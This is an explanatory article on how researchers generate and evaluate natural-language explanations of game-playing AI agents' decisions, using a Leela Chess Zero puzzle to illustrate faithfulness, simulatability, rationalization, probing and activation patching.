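# Explaining in Words What an AI Agent Is Deciding Against an Opponent

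## Agents, opponents and the decision to be explained

An AI agent is a system that observes a situation and chooses an action. Such programs play the negotiation game Diplomacy, and they beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker. They choose moves by doing arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, so a person who watches, learns from or plays against one sees its move but not the reason for it. When the Go program AlphaGo played its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, its team put the chance of a human choosing that move at one in 10,000 (Press and Golubev, 2026, *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*). Chess players have the same difficulty with chess programs. Viswanathan Anand, five times world champion, said in an interview that people can still disagree with a chess program but "have lost the ability to explain why" (quoted in Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026, *Communicating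 Chess Strategies in Natural Language*).

Several research groups now build systems that explain an agent's decisions in ordinary language. Judging those explanations requires a few terms, and a single chess position can illustrate most of them.

### One position, from board to numbers

The position is a puzzle from the chess site Lichess that Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) followed through a neural network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. It is Black's turn. White's king is in the corner on h1 with a pawn in front of it on h2 (columns run from a to h, rows from 1 to 8). Black has a knight on f5, a rook on e6 and a queen on d4 that guards g1, the only square the king could escape to. Black wins by sacrificing the knight. It moves to g3 with check, White's h-pawn captures it, and the rook moves to h6, giving checkmate down the column the pawn has left.

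The *state* is the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is, and a few other items such as castling rights. An *action* is a legal move, and Black has 38 here. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose an action, usually a probability for each legal action. A *value* is the agent's estimate of how well it will do from a given state.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, gets both its policy and its value from one network. The version that Sandmann and colleagues studied receives the state as 112 grids of eight by eight. Twelve grids show where the pieces stand, with one grid for each kind of piece in each colour. Another marks a repeated position, 91 give the same information for the seven previous positions, and the last eight hold castling rights, the side to move and similar information. The network regroups these inputs by square, so that each of the 64 squares has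 its own list of numbers (a vector), and then expands each vector to 768 numbers. Fifteen layers update these vectors one after another. In every layer, each square's vector receives information from the others, so the rook on e6 can affect what the network computes about g3.

This stack of layers is an *encoder*, a network that turns a state into vectors from which something else can compute an action. The vectors between input and output are the network's *hidden state*. After the last layer, the hidden state for this puzzle has 49,152 numbers (64 × 768), none of which has a label such as "open h-file".

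Small output networks, called heads, then read the hidden state. The policy head scores every pair of starting and destination squares, drops the illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. The value head produces probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Leela's newer networks, which keep the same basic layout. For the puzzle, the policy head gives the knight sacrifice a probability of 87.55%. The second-ranked move, a rook retreat to e8, gets 1.35%. A queen check on g1, which looks forceful but loses the queen, gets 0.28%.

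The network can play from these probabilities alone, and plays well: Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, report a Lichess rating above 2600 for a Leela network that gets one pass over each position. A full *engine*, the usual word for a chess program, adds *search*. It tries out sequences of moves, evaluates the positions they lead to and compares the results. Leela's search grows a tree of positions from the current one, and at each position s in the tree it follows the move a with the highest score on

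Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value found so far below the move, P is the probability from the policy head, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N(s) is the total over all moves in that position, and c is a factor that grows slowly. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves with a high policy probability that the search has hardly tried. With the probabilities above and equal visit counts, the second term is roughly 300 times larger for the knight sacrifice than for the queen check, so the search tries the sacrifice first. When it reaches checkmate, it gives the position the exact value of a win instead of running the network. It then passes the result back up the line, flipping the sign at every *ply* (one move by one side) because a win for Black is a loss for White. When the search ends, the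 engine plays the move with the most visits.

The *principal variation*, or main line, is the sequence of best moves an engine expects from both sides. Here it is three plies long: knight to g3, pawn takes knight, rook to h6 mate.

Engines usually state value in *centipawns*, hundredths of a pawn. The puzzle has no natural centipawn value, since in a forced mate the distance to mate takes the number's place. A quieter position shows the ordinary case. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, print an analysis by their model, QUEEN, which recommends moving the white queen to c2 and estimates White's advantage at 0.54 pawns, or 54 centipawns. White need not be half a pawn ahead in material, or in anything else one could count on the board. The FAQ of Stockfish, the top engine on a leading computer rating list, now ties the unit to results: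 an advantage of one pawn means a 50% probability of winning, and zero means equal chances with a draw almost certain. Cui and colleagues use a different conversion, from Lichess:

win probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

This gives about 55% for QUEEN's 54 centipawns and 59% for a full pawn. The Lichess formula returns 50% at zero, where Stockfish's scale has hardly any wins, because the two scales measure different things. A sentence like "White has a 55% chance" therefore depends on the conversion used.

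### Describing a decision and explaining it

An explanation connects an action to a consequence that the other actions lack, as in "Black gave up the knight because White has to take it, and taking it lets the rook give mate." "Black is attacking the king" only describes the puzzle move. It is equally true of the queen check that loses the game, so it cannot be why Black chose the knight.

Press and Golubev build their method on this point. They call an explanation contrastive when it states what becomes true after one candidate move but not after another. Checking a description requires only the current board, but checking an explanation requires considering later positions that may never arise.

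The word "because" is ambiguous, though. It can introduce a fact about chess (why the move is good) or a fact about the agent (the computation that led to the move). Press and Golubev say that their score concerns the ideas that separate good positions from bad ones, not whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. A text is *faithful* if it describes the agent's computation correctly, but a text can teach chess very well without being faithful.

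A decision is also only a small part of a strategy. Cui and colleagues define a complete strategy as a mapping that assigns a move to every state in which it is the player's turn. The knight sacrifice is one entry in that mapping. An explanation of it can leave out what Black would have done against a different arrangement of White's pieces.

Leela's network learned from games that the program played against itself. Training pushed the policy head towards the search's visit counts and the value head towards the final results. This training may explain a general tendency to make or avoid sacrifices, but it does not explain why the knight went to g3.

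### What an opponent changes

In an *adversarial setting*, the result of an agent's action depends on others whose aims conflict with its own, unlike in route planning, where the roads do not react to the planner's choice. This difference changes what an explanation has to contain.

Against an opponent, the value of an action depends on the reply. After the pawn takes on g3, Black is down a knight, so a text that listed only the move's effect on material would make it look like a blunder. Conversely, Press and Golubev point out that a side with extra material may be lost because the opponent has a reply that forces mate. Engines assume strong replies and record them in the main line, but a real opponent may play something else. A plan that does well against one opponent can be highly *exploitable*, meaning that it loses heavily to the opponent best suited to beat it. Cui and colleagues illustrate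 this with rock-paper-scissors, where always playing rock breaks even against an opponent who picks at random but loses every time to one who always plays paper.

The reason for a move therefore often lies in moves that nobody plays. In the quieter position above, QUEEN's text also considers the natural pawn advance to e4 and gives the line against it, in which Black exchanges pawns, puts a knight on g4, and captures the white bishop on f2. White plays the queen move instead, so the record of the game does not show the knight on g4, though it is a large part of the case for the queen move.

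Poker players, unlike chess players, cannot see the full state of the game. A player's reason for betting can depend on cards hidden from the opponent and on guesses about the opponent's cards, and a good player will sometimes vary the action at random. An explanation of the bet therefore has to cover what the agent knew, which a spectator who can see every hand can easily get wrong.

The opponent may also read the explanation. "I am betting because my hand is weak and you will probably fold" is no longer a good reason once the other player has read it. The problem is milder in chess. One move before the puzzle begins, White would have learned what to prevent by reading "Black is preparing to sacrifice on g3". Once the knight has landed, the same sentence does Black no harm, because White has to capture anyway. How much an explanation should reveal therefore depends on who reads it and when,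 regardless of whether it is true.

### Why most of the evidence comes from chess

To judge whether an explanation is right, a researcher needs some idea of the right answer, and chess engines come close to providing one. They have been far stronger than people for decades, though Monroe and colleagues consider them opaque even to experts. Cui and colleagues concede that engines are not formally optimal but treat their moves and evaluations as ground truth, as do most researchers in the field. This convention is reasonable, but "correct" in these studies generally means "in agreement with Stockfish after a set amount of search".

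A few lines of code can settle many smaller facts without an engine, such as which pieces give check, which defend d5, or whether a move is legal. Bhaskar and colleagues generated and verified all the answers in their first round of training questions this way. Chess also has plenty of written material. Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, chose chess partly for its public collections of games and commentary, and added 1,900 narrated games from a YouTube channel.

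Much of the evidence, however, comes from puzzles, where one move wins and the rest are clearly worse. This makes puzzles convenient for experiments but unlike most of a real game. Selecting only certain puzzles can make them even less typical. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that the full network solved and a weaker one did not. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, typically to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original collection.

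Chess also has only two players, no dice and no hidden cards, so it lacks features that matter in other settings. Cui and colleagues considered language games such as Diplomacy and Werewolf but decided against them because no program had shown superhuman play that could stand in for the optimal strategy. Poker programs do far exceed human players, but poker has hidden cards. Press and Golubev also ran their chess method on Go, draughts and shogi, and Cui and colleagues tried theirs on Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. These are useful tests of whether a method depends on the details of one game. But all four games still have two players and no hidden information, so the tests don't show how the methods would fare with bluffing, luck or a third player.

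### From position to sentence

The other ingredient is a *language model*, a network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and produces text by repeating that prediction. It also has hidden states, but they stand for pieces of text rather than squares of a board. Bhaskar and colleagues call chess engines "silent experts", strong players that output no prose. Language models write fluent commentary but choose weaker moves. In games reported in the same paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol reached an estimated rating of 2071, compared with 2730 for the median Grandmaster.

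Most systems in this field connect the agent to a language model. The agent's encoder turns the state into a hidden state, and its heads use that to produce a policy and a value. Designs differ in what they pass to the language model. It may get the output as text, such as Harini and colleagues' example "Nc2: P=0.34, +0.12", which gives a move with its probability and value. It may also get the hidden state through a *bridge*, a trained component that converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can process alongside words. Harini and colleagues' bridge turns the encoder's output into 32 extra vectors in the language model's input. The language model then writes a sentence, and some systems add a recommended move and a main line. The last step is to check the explanation. For the puzzle, a short program can confirm that White has to capture on g3 and that the rook then gives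 mate, but finding out whether that mate raised the knight move to 87.55% takes experiments on the network.

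## What makes an explanation faithful

The knight sacrifice on g3 forces mate, but that fact about chess does not settle why Leela's network preferred it. A reader can compare a sentence about the move with several different things:

- the facts of the game, such as which pieces give check and which replies are legal
- the best play, or whether the stated reason really makes this move better than the others
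- the computation that produced this agent's choice
- the agent's behaviour in similar states, or whether the sentence leads a reader to expect what the agent does there

A short program can check an explanation's claims about the facts of the position, and a strong engine can check its claims about the best play. Checking claims about the agent's computation requires access to its network, and checking claims about its behaviour requires running the agent on other positions.

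### Four sentences about one move

Suppose Leela's network plays the puzzle without search, so that it runs once and picks the move with the highest probability. A commentator might write any of these sentences about it:

| Sentence | Facts of the game | Best play | Computation | Similar states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The knight move gives check." | True | Fails | Incomplete at best | Fails |
| "The knight draws the h-pawn away, and the rook mates on h6." | True | Passes | Unknown without experiments | Fails if the queen stops guarding g1 |
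| "The network played out all 38 legal moves and found that this one forces mate." | True about the mate | Passes | False | Mostly passes |
| "The policy head gave this move 87.55%, far more than any other." | Nothing to check | No reason given | True | No help |

The knight move and the losing queen move both give check, so giving check does not distinguish them. The sentence about the rook is what a good chess teacher would write, but it leaves out the queen. If the queen did not cover g1, White's king could step out of the final check, so a strong agent would normally keep its knight. The sentence would not lead a reader to expect that.

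The sentence about 38 moves is inaccurate because, without search, the network plays out no moves. Yet a reader who believes it will expect the agent to take forced mates and avoid sacrifices that gain nothing, and an agent this strong usually will. The sentence about the policy head is accurate, but a reader cannot apply its number to another position.

A faithful explanation of an agent's move can contain faulty chess reasoning. If an agent gives up a knight because its value estimate doesn't account for a defence, an accurate explanation of the decision has to include that error. Replacing the error with a sound chess reason would make the explanation less accurate about the agent.

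### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful to what produced the decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warned against confusing plausibility with faithfulness. Their example is a text generator trained on human-written explanations to justify another component's decisions. It learns what explanations look like, but nothing guarantees that its text reflects how the decision was made. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

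*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), by the same researchers, argues that developers should not pursue plausibility, because plausible text is convincing whether or not the system was right. This seems too strict for chess teaching, where a student needs reasons that make sense to a person. But it is a good argument against using human approval as evidence of faithfulness, since most chess players would probably accept the sentence about 38 moves.

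Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a network's reasons directly. Every test uses a stand-in for them, and different stand-ins give conflicting results. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, trained language models to do better on one faithfulness test at a time and found that the gains did not consistently carry over to other tests. Calling an explanation faithful therefore means little without saying which test it passed.

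### Causing the action, or only agreeing with it

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) offers two useful definitions from research on self-driving cars. It studies models that take in camera images, write out their reasoning and then output a path for the car. The reasoning has three parts: a description of the scene, a justification, and a manoeuvre such as "lane keeping" or "turn right".

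Such a model is *mechanistically faithful* if the written reasoning causally mediates the action, meaning that the scene affects the path only by way of the text. The test is an intervention. If an experimenter overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the path has to turn right, even though the camera still shows a road that called for staying in lane. With o for the camera's observation, z for the written manoeuvre and a for the path, the condition is

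p(a | do(z = turn right), o) = p(a | z = turn right)

Here "do" means that the experimenter sets the manoeuvre instead of letting the model write it. The right-hand side omits the observation because it should have no influence once the manoeuvre is fixed.

Most chess commentary needs an adapted version of this test. If the network chose the move before the language model started writing, the words cannot have caused it, though the factors they mention could have. To test a factor such as the rook's later move to h6, an experimenter would have to find where the network represents it, disturb that representation without changing the board, and see whether the knight move's 87.55% falls.

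*Behavioural faithfulness*, as Foutter and colleagues use the term, requires less, and researchers can assess it from the text and the action without intervening. The parts of one decision must agree with each other, but the text need not predict what the agent will do elsewhere. Foutter and colleagues check whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the manoeuvre fits the justification, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification, and they count any mismatch as a failure.

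A mechanistically faithful model would pass all these consistency checks, provided the checks are accurate. Failing one can therefore show that an explanation is unfaithful, but passing them all does not prove that it is faithful, because a model can compute its path without using the text and still write text that agrees with the path.

Even consistency is hard to achieve. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, a model trained only for accurate paths produced fully consistent reasoning 43.4% of the time. Adding a reward for consistency raised this to 61.4% but made path errors about 4% larger. Google's Gemini both supplied the labels behind the reward and graded the results, so some of the gain may come from learning to match Gemini's judgments. The researchers then edited hazards into 66 scenes. In one, the model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist,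 but it sped up. The model with the consistency reward both described the hazard and responded to it properly in only 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for the best existing driving model they tested, a difference of about two scenes.

### Predicting what the agent will do

*Simulatability* is the degree to which an explanation lets a reader predict the agent. Take an explanation e of one decision and n new states s₁, …, sₙ. Write π(sᵢ) for the action the agent chooses in state sᵢ, and r(sᵢ, e) for the action a reader predicts after reading e. Then

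S(e) = (1/n) · (number of states sᵢ in which r(sᵢ, e) = π(sᵢ))

How well simulation tests an explanation depends on which states the reader is asked about. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, where the reader predicts the output for the same input that the explanation is about, from counterfactual simulation, where the input changes. Forward simulation is nearly useless for testing chess commentary, because the commentary usually names the move and the reader only has to copy it. A better test is to move the queen off the diagonal to g1 and ask the reader what the agent will do now.

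A high score for predicting an agent's moves can have little to do with the explanation. Suppose a grandmaster predicts a strong agent's moves in 100 new positions by working out the best move in each, and gets 90 right. After reading the explanation, she gets 91 right. A beginner improves from 30 to 45. The explanation helped the beginner much more, even though the grandmaster's final score is far higher (0.91 compared with 0.45).

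Researchers therefore subtract the score that the reader gets without the explanation, S(∅). Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide by the room left for improvement:

normalized gain = (S(e) − S(∅)) / (1 − S(∅))

This gives 0.10 for the grandmaster and about 0.21 for the beginner. A value of 1 means the explanation made prediction perfect, 0 means it added nothing, and a negative value means it misled the reader.

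Mayne and colleagues applied this measure to 18 language models, which answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease and explained their answers. Five models then acted as readers and predicted the answers to 7,000 related questions, most of which differed from the original in at most two details. The explanations gave normalized gains between 11% and 36.5%. But depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were reversed.

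The most informative part of the study replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gains fell only slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the other families. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. That is a fair reading, but a writer with no access to the original decision still provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Good prediction is therefore weak evidence that a text describes the agent's computation. Hong and Roth, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, with people or language models as the predictors. That is risky, because the sentence about 38 moves would do well on such a test while being false about the network.

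Readers who solve the task themselves are a problem in practice too. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan et al., 2026) used language models as readers to predict how another model would classify texts. The classifier was wrong on half the test cases, so a reader who always gave the correct class would score 0.5. On several datasets, readers given only the task and the class names scored above 0.7, so they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any explanation. Adding explanations changed most scores only a little.

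Poché and colleagues recommend testing more heavily on the model's errors. In chess, those would be positions where the agent doesn't play the best move, because a reader who knows only good play will predict wrongly there. Puzzles the agent solves are close to the worst choice, since its move and the best move are the same. Improving the agent makes the problem worse. Similarly, in *Self-CTRL* (2026), training a language model to act on its own stated rules raised the accuracy of predictions made without the rules from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less room for the rules to improve them.

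If an agent randomizes, that limits how high the score can go. Mayne and colleagues found that one model they tested, Qwen3-32B, sometimes gave different answers to the same question. They calculated that even a reader who knew its most likely answer to every question could reach a normalized gain of only 77.8%. A poker program that mixes bets and checks on purpose would limit the score for the same reason, so a reader would do better to predict its probabilities than its next action.

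### Reasons borrowed from people

A *rationalization* is a reason a person might give for an action, produced without access to what caused it. Between 2017 and 2019, Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and their colleagues built systems designed to produce rationalizations. They tested these systems on Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road between cars and then a river on floating logs. Frogger has obstacles but no opponent, so these studies do not cover adversarial settings.

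To build the earliest system, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (*Rationalization*, 2017) recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played. They turned the resulting 225 pairs of actions and remarks into a grammar, a set of rules that generates typical remarks for a given situation. They then used the grammar to produce training sentences for every combination of a state, an action and the state that followed. An *encoder-decoder* learned from these sentences to translate game events into English. This design, then common in machine translation, uses one network to compress a sequence of symbols into vectors and another to write a sentence from them. The encoder plays no part in choosing the frog's moves.

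The researchers measured accuracy on 20% of the examples, which they had held back. They matched each sentence the network wrote to the most similar sentence the grammar could produce, and checked whether that matching sentence came from the right rule. The network was right 77.7% of the time on a map with 25% obstacles, 68.7% with 50%, and 80% with 75%. Always choosing the most common rule was right between 16.8% and 20.4% of the time, and choosing a sentence at random was never right.

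These are good results for translation, but they show only that the network learned to reproduce the grammar's sentences. Its input contains the positions and the move, but nothing from the agent's policy or values, so two agents that made the same move in the same state for different reasons would get the same sentence.

In a separate test, 53 people watched videos of three robots that moved identically through a disguised version of the game. One rationalized its moves, another only announced them ("I will move right"), and the third displayed numbers. People were most satisfied with the rationalizing robot and least satisfied with the one that displayed numbers, and all the differences were statistically significant. One participant wrote that the remarks let them "get into" the robot's mind.

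The grammar took a lot of work to write, so the group replaced it with remarks from real players. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected more than 2,000 remarks from 60 players, pausing the game for ten seconds after each move so that the player could explain it. They trained two versions of the translator, a focused one that saw a seven-by-seven window around the frog and a complete one that saw the whole board.

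The researchers then asked 128 people to rate the sentences for how human they sounded, how well they justified the move, how understandable they made it, and how much confidence they inspired. Both versions beat remarks drawn at random from the collection, a weak baseline, but fell short of the best human remarks. Another 65 people compared the two versions and preferred the complete one. Of these, 48 said it gave them more confidence in the agent, and 15 said the focused version did. The margins were similar when they were asked which style they would want from a robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18).

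Human players made the frog's moves in both studies, so there was no program whose computation the explanations could have matched. Participants still drew conclusions about a program. One said of the complete version that "it thinks about future steps", although the moves were the same in both conditions and only the text differed. The researchers also mention that a simple learning agent plays Frogger well when it sees only a limited window. The complete version could explain such an agent's move by citing a log outside that window. People preferred the complete version, but it would be more likely than the other version to be wrong about this agent's reasons.

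Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues state in *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents* that their rationales "do not reveal the true decision making process of an agent". In the 2019 paper, they write "do not necessarily reveal" and replace "rationalization" with "rationale generation", partly because the older word can suggest making excuses.

### Whether rationalizations are useful anyway

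Ehsan and colleagues (2017) defend rationalization by comparing it with ordinary conversation. People often don't know what caused their own behaviour and make up a plausible reason when asked, yet listeners still get some insight from the answer. The researchers add that rationalizations are fast enough for real-time use and easy for non-experts to follow, but accept that more accurate explanations may have to supplement them.

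Chess offers some evidence that such text can teach. Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, had 60 non-expert players practise endgames against Stockfish over three days. One group got no help, a second saw the best move highlighted, and a third also saw a sentence built from the largest terms in Stockfish's evaluation function, such as the danger to a king. A fourth group's sentences could also mention captures, checks and checkmates, which that function does not explicitly represent. The researchers measured progress in games played without help.

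Players who got the extended sentences won significantly more often than those who got no text, while players who got sentences based on the evaluation function alone did not. This gives only limited support for using reasons from outside the engine, because the difference between the two kinds of sentence was not significant. Stockfish's search also finds checkmates even though its evaluation function has no term for them, so "this leads to mate" may well have been closer to why the engine chose the move than "this improves mobility".

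In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) suggest treating a language model's explanations as arguments for a person to weigh, rather than as reports of how the model reached its answer. For example, a doctor could read the evidence for and against several diagnoses and then decide. This works well when the reader can check the argument. A chess player, for example, can test "the rook mates on h6" on a board without knowing anything about Leela.

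Reading an explanation as an argument works badly when the reader wants to find out what is wrong with the agent. A system that learned from people's reasons for their own moves will tend to supply a sensible reason for a bad move too. If an agent gives up a knight because it misjudged a defence, but the system explains the move as an attack on the king, a developer will look for the fault in the wrong place. An opponent who could have exploited the misjudgement will not learn of it either. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept much of this. They cite studies in which people found explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong, and they write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is hard to reconcile with their advice to read explanations as arguments.

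Showing people the agent's actual numbers instead of words can still mislead them. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes a later study in which three robots again behaved identically. One displayed its real value estimates for the available actions, without labels. People with a background in AI took the numbers as a sign of logical thinking, while people without one took them as a sign of intelligence because they were hard to understand. Both groups trusted the numbers more than they had reason to, though nobody had tried to deceive them.

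Das and Chernova always showed players Stockfish's choice of move, in positions with a quick forced win, so a poor reason could not lead them to a bad move. Most readers lack this protection. When an agent makes mistakes, the reader also has to judge the move, and a convincing rationalization makes that harder.

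## What the agent's network encodes about a position

An explanation of an agent's move can be faithful only if it describes something the agent computes, so researchers have looked inside chess and Go networks for concepts, plans and future moves.

### How the squares exchange information

Leela's network is a *transformer*, the design behind most language models, and has one vector per square. *Attention heads* move information between the squares. Each head assigns a weight to each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, and the weight sets how much one square's vector contributes to the other's. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 24 heads in each of its 15 layers.

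Many attention heads link squares that a piece could move between. Of the 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 that mainly link squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, found similar heads in a larger network of the same family, along with one that always attends to the opponent's queen.

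The policy head scores a move using only the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Any information that affects the score of the knight sacrifice from f5 to g3 must therefore be in the vectors of those two squares by the last layer. The value head combines the vectors of all 64 squares.

These outputs can depend on fairly subtle features of a position. In one of Monroe and Chalmers' positions, Black can trap a white rook on b3 by pushing a pawn to b4. Their network gave the push 37% and Black a 40.3% chance of winning. When they removed White's pawn from b2, the trap no longer worked. Although the removal left Black better off in material, Black's winning chance fell to 17.1% and the push to 4.76%. So the output depends on the b2 pawn, but we can't tell from this whether the hidden state contains anything like "trapped rook".

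### Finding a concept with a probe

A *linear probe* is a simple formula for computing a concept from a network's hidden state. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, applied probes to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Leela is an open-source recreation of it. For a concept such as king safety, the method goes like this:

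1. Choose a function that gives the concept a value c in any position. The researchers took many from Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more, for things such as forks and pins.
2. Run the network on 100,000 positions from human games and record the hidden state h after one layer (16,384 numbers in AlphaZero).
3. Find the weights w and the constant b that make w · h + b as close as possible to c, by minimizing

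   (1/N) Σ (w · hₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ (Σ |wᵢ| + |b|)

   where N is the number of positions. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero.
4. Test the formula on 30,000 new positions.
5. Repeat the procedure with the raw board instead of h, and with random numbers instead of c.

The comparison with the raw board matters because the board already contains everything needed to work out king safety, and a layer can only rearrange that information so that a simple formula can extract it. McGrath and colleagues found that many concepts were easier to compute from AlphaZero's hidden states than from the board, though rarely perfectly. They also used the concepts to predict AlphaZero's value output at different stages of training. Material mattered most early on, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

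*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) used the words of human teachers instead of hand-written functions. The data were 9,524 Go games with 458,182 comments by volunteer reviewers. Probes predicted from a network's hidden state whether the comment on a position contained a term such as "atari", a threat to capture stones on the next move. A probe's score is how often it ranks a position whose comment has the word above one whose comment lacks it, so guessing scores 0.5. For a network trained by self-play, "pincer" (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) scored 0.91 and "force" only 0.58. The average was 0.70 for words, compared with 0.98 for patterns that a program can detect on the board, such as walls of stones. The patterns were easiest to predict from early layers and the words from later ones.

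Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that the later layers encode abstractions similar to those in human commentary. They may be right, but reviewers often mention things that did not happen in the game and leave out what everyone can see, so these probes predict what a teacher would bring up. A second network, trained to imitate human moves and playing at amateur level, gave almost the same scores (a correlation of 0.97). We can therefore learn little from the scores about why a much stronger network would choose a different move.

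McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation. A probe can extract king safety from a hidden state even if the layers that produce the move don't use it.

### Testing whether the network uses it

To test whether a network uses what its hidden state contains, Jenner and colleagues used *activation patching*. Their main example is the same combination as the g3 puzzle with the colours reversed: White's knight goes to g6, a pawn captures it, and the rook mates on h4. The steps are:

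1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability p of the best move.
2. Change one detail of the board, for instance by adding a pawn, so that the network's probability for that move falls below 10%. Choose a change that hardly affects the output of a much weaker network, since an obvious change would reveal little about look-ahead.
3. Run the network on the altered board and save its vectors.
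4. Run it on the original board again, but at one layer replace one square's vector with the saved one. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.
5. Measure how far the move's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), have fallen.

If the later layers did not use what the vector encodes, the swap would leave the output unchanged. A large fall means the output depends on that information, but a small fall is harder to interpret because the network may hold the same information in several places.

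Jenner and colleagues ran this test on about 22,500 puzzles. The most informative square was the one where the player's next move would land, h4 in the example. Replacing its vector at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the *first* move by 1.88 on average. A fall of that size would reduce the probability of the knight sacrifice on g3 from 87.55% to about 52%. For a strict comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among all other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands. These largest effects averaged 0.55.

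In later layers, the sensitive square was the one where the first move lands, which suggests that information travels there from the mating square. One attention head in layer 12 appears to carry some of this information. Jenner and colleagues set the single weight linking the two squares in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log-odds fell by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. A probe also identified the later move's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

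This is good evidence of *learned look-ahead*, meaning that the network's choice of move depends on an internal representation of a later move. "The rook mates on h6" could therefore be a faithful reason for the choice, though patching would have to confirm it for that particular puzzle. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They chose hard puzzles, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move.

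The evidence is also weaker for the opponent's moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that probes could decode the opponent's replies, but patching gave no conclusive evidence that the network used them. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the replies in their puzzles were mostly obvious, or because hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move any worse. An explanation that cites the player's own later move, such as "because the rook then mates", currently has better support as a description of the network than one that cites the opponent's reply, such as "because White has to take".

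Cruz also extended the tests to longer lines, counting each side's moves separately. The fifth move mattered in most groups of puzzles, and the seventh seemed close to the limit of how far ahead the network looks. In another 609 puzzles, the network split its probability about evenly between two good moves. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This suggests that the network compares alternative lines, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

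### Tracing a mistake

Both methods require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead broke a newer Leela network, BT4, into parts and then tried to name them. They trained substitutes for its layers that approximate each layer's output using a set of *features*. Each feature adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a square's vector. Every layer has 16,384 features for its attention heads and another 16,384 for the rest of its computation, with 30 of each active on any one square.

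The researchers named some features by looking at where they were active, then checked each name with a rule. A feature for the player's own pawns matched its rule perfectly. Another, labelled as the opponent's queen threatening mate, matched its rule in 67% of the cases where it was active, but it was active in only 10% of the cases the rule covers.

Their main case study is a position in which White can give mate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen. BT4 finds 99.6% of such mates, but here it ranked a pawn capture on g7 first, at 35.8%. Lin and colleagues then intervened on several features:

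| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block three features that carry the d3 bishop's control to h7 | 23.4% |
| Subtract those three features at double strength | 0.7% |
| Copy "the opponent's rook covers this square" onto h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature for White's own pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove that pawn from the board | 91.7% |

A faithful account of why the network preferred the pawn capture has to include the pawn on g2, even though that pawn has nothing to do with the mate and no chess teacher would mention it. A teacher explaining the mate would mention the bishop, which protects the queen on h7, and the black rook, which does not guard that square.

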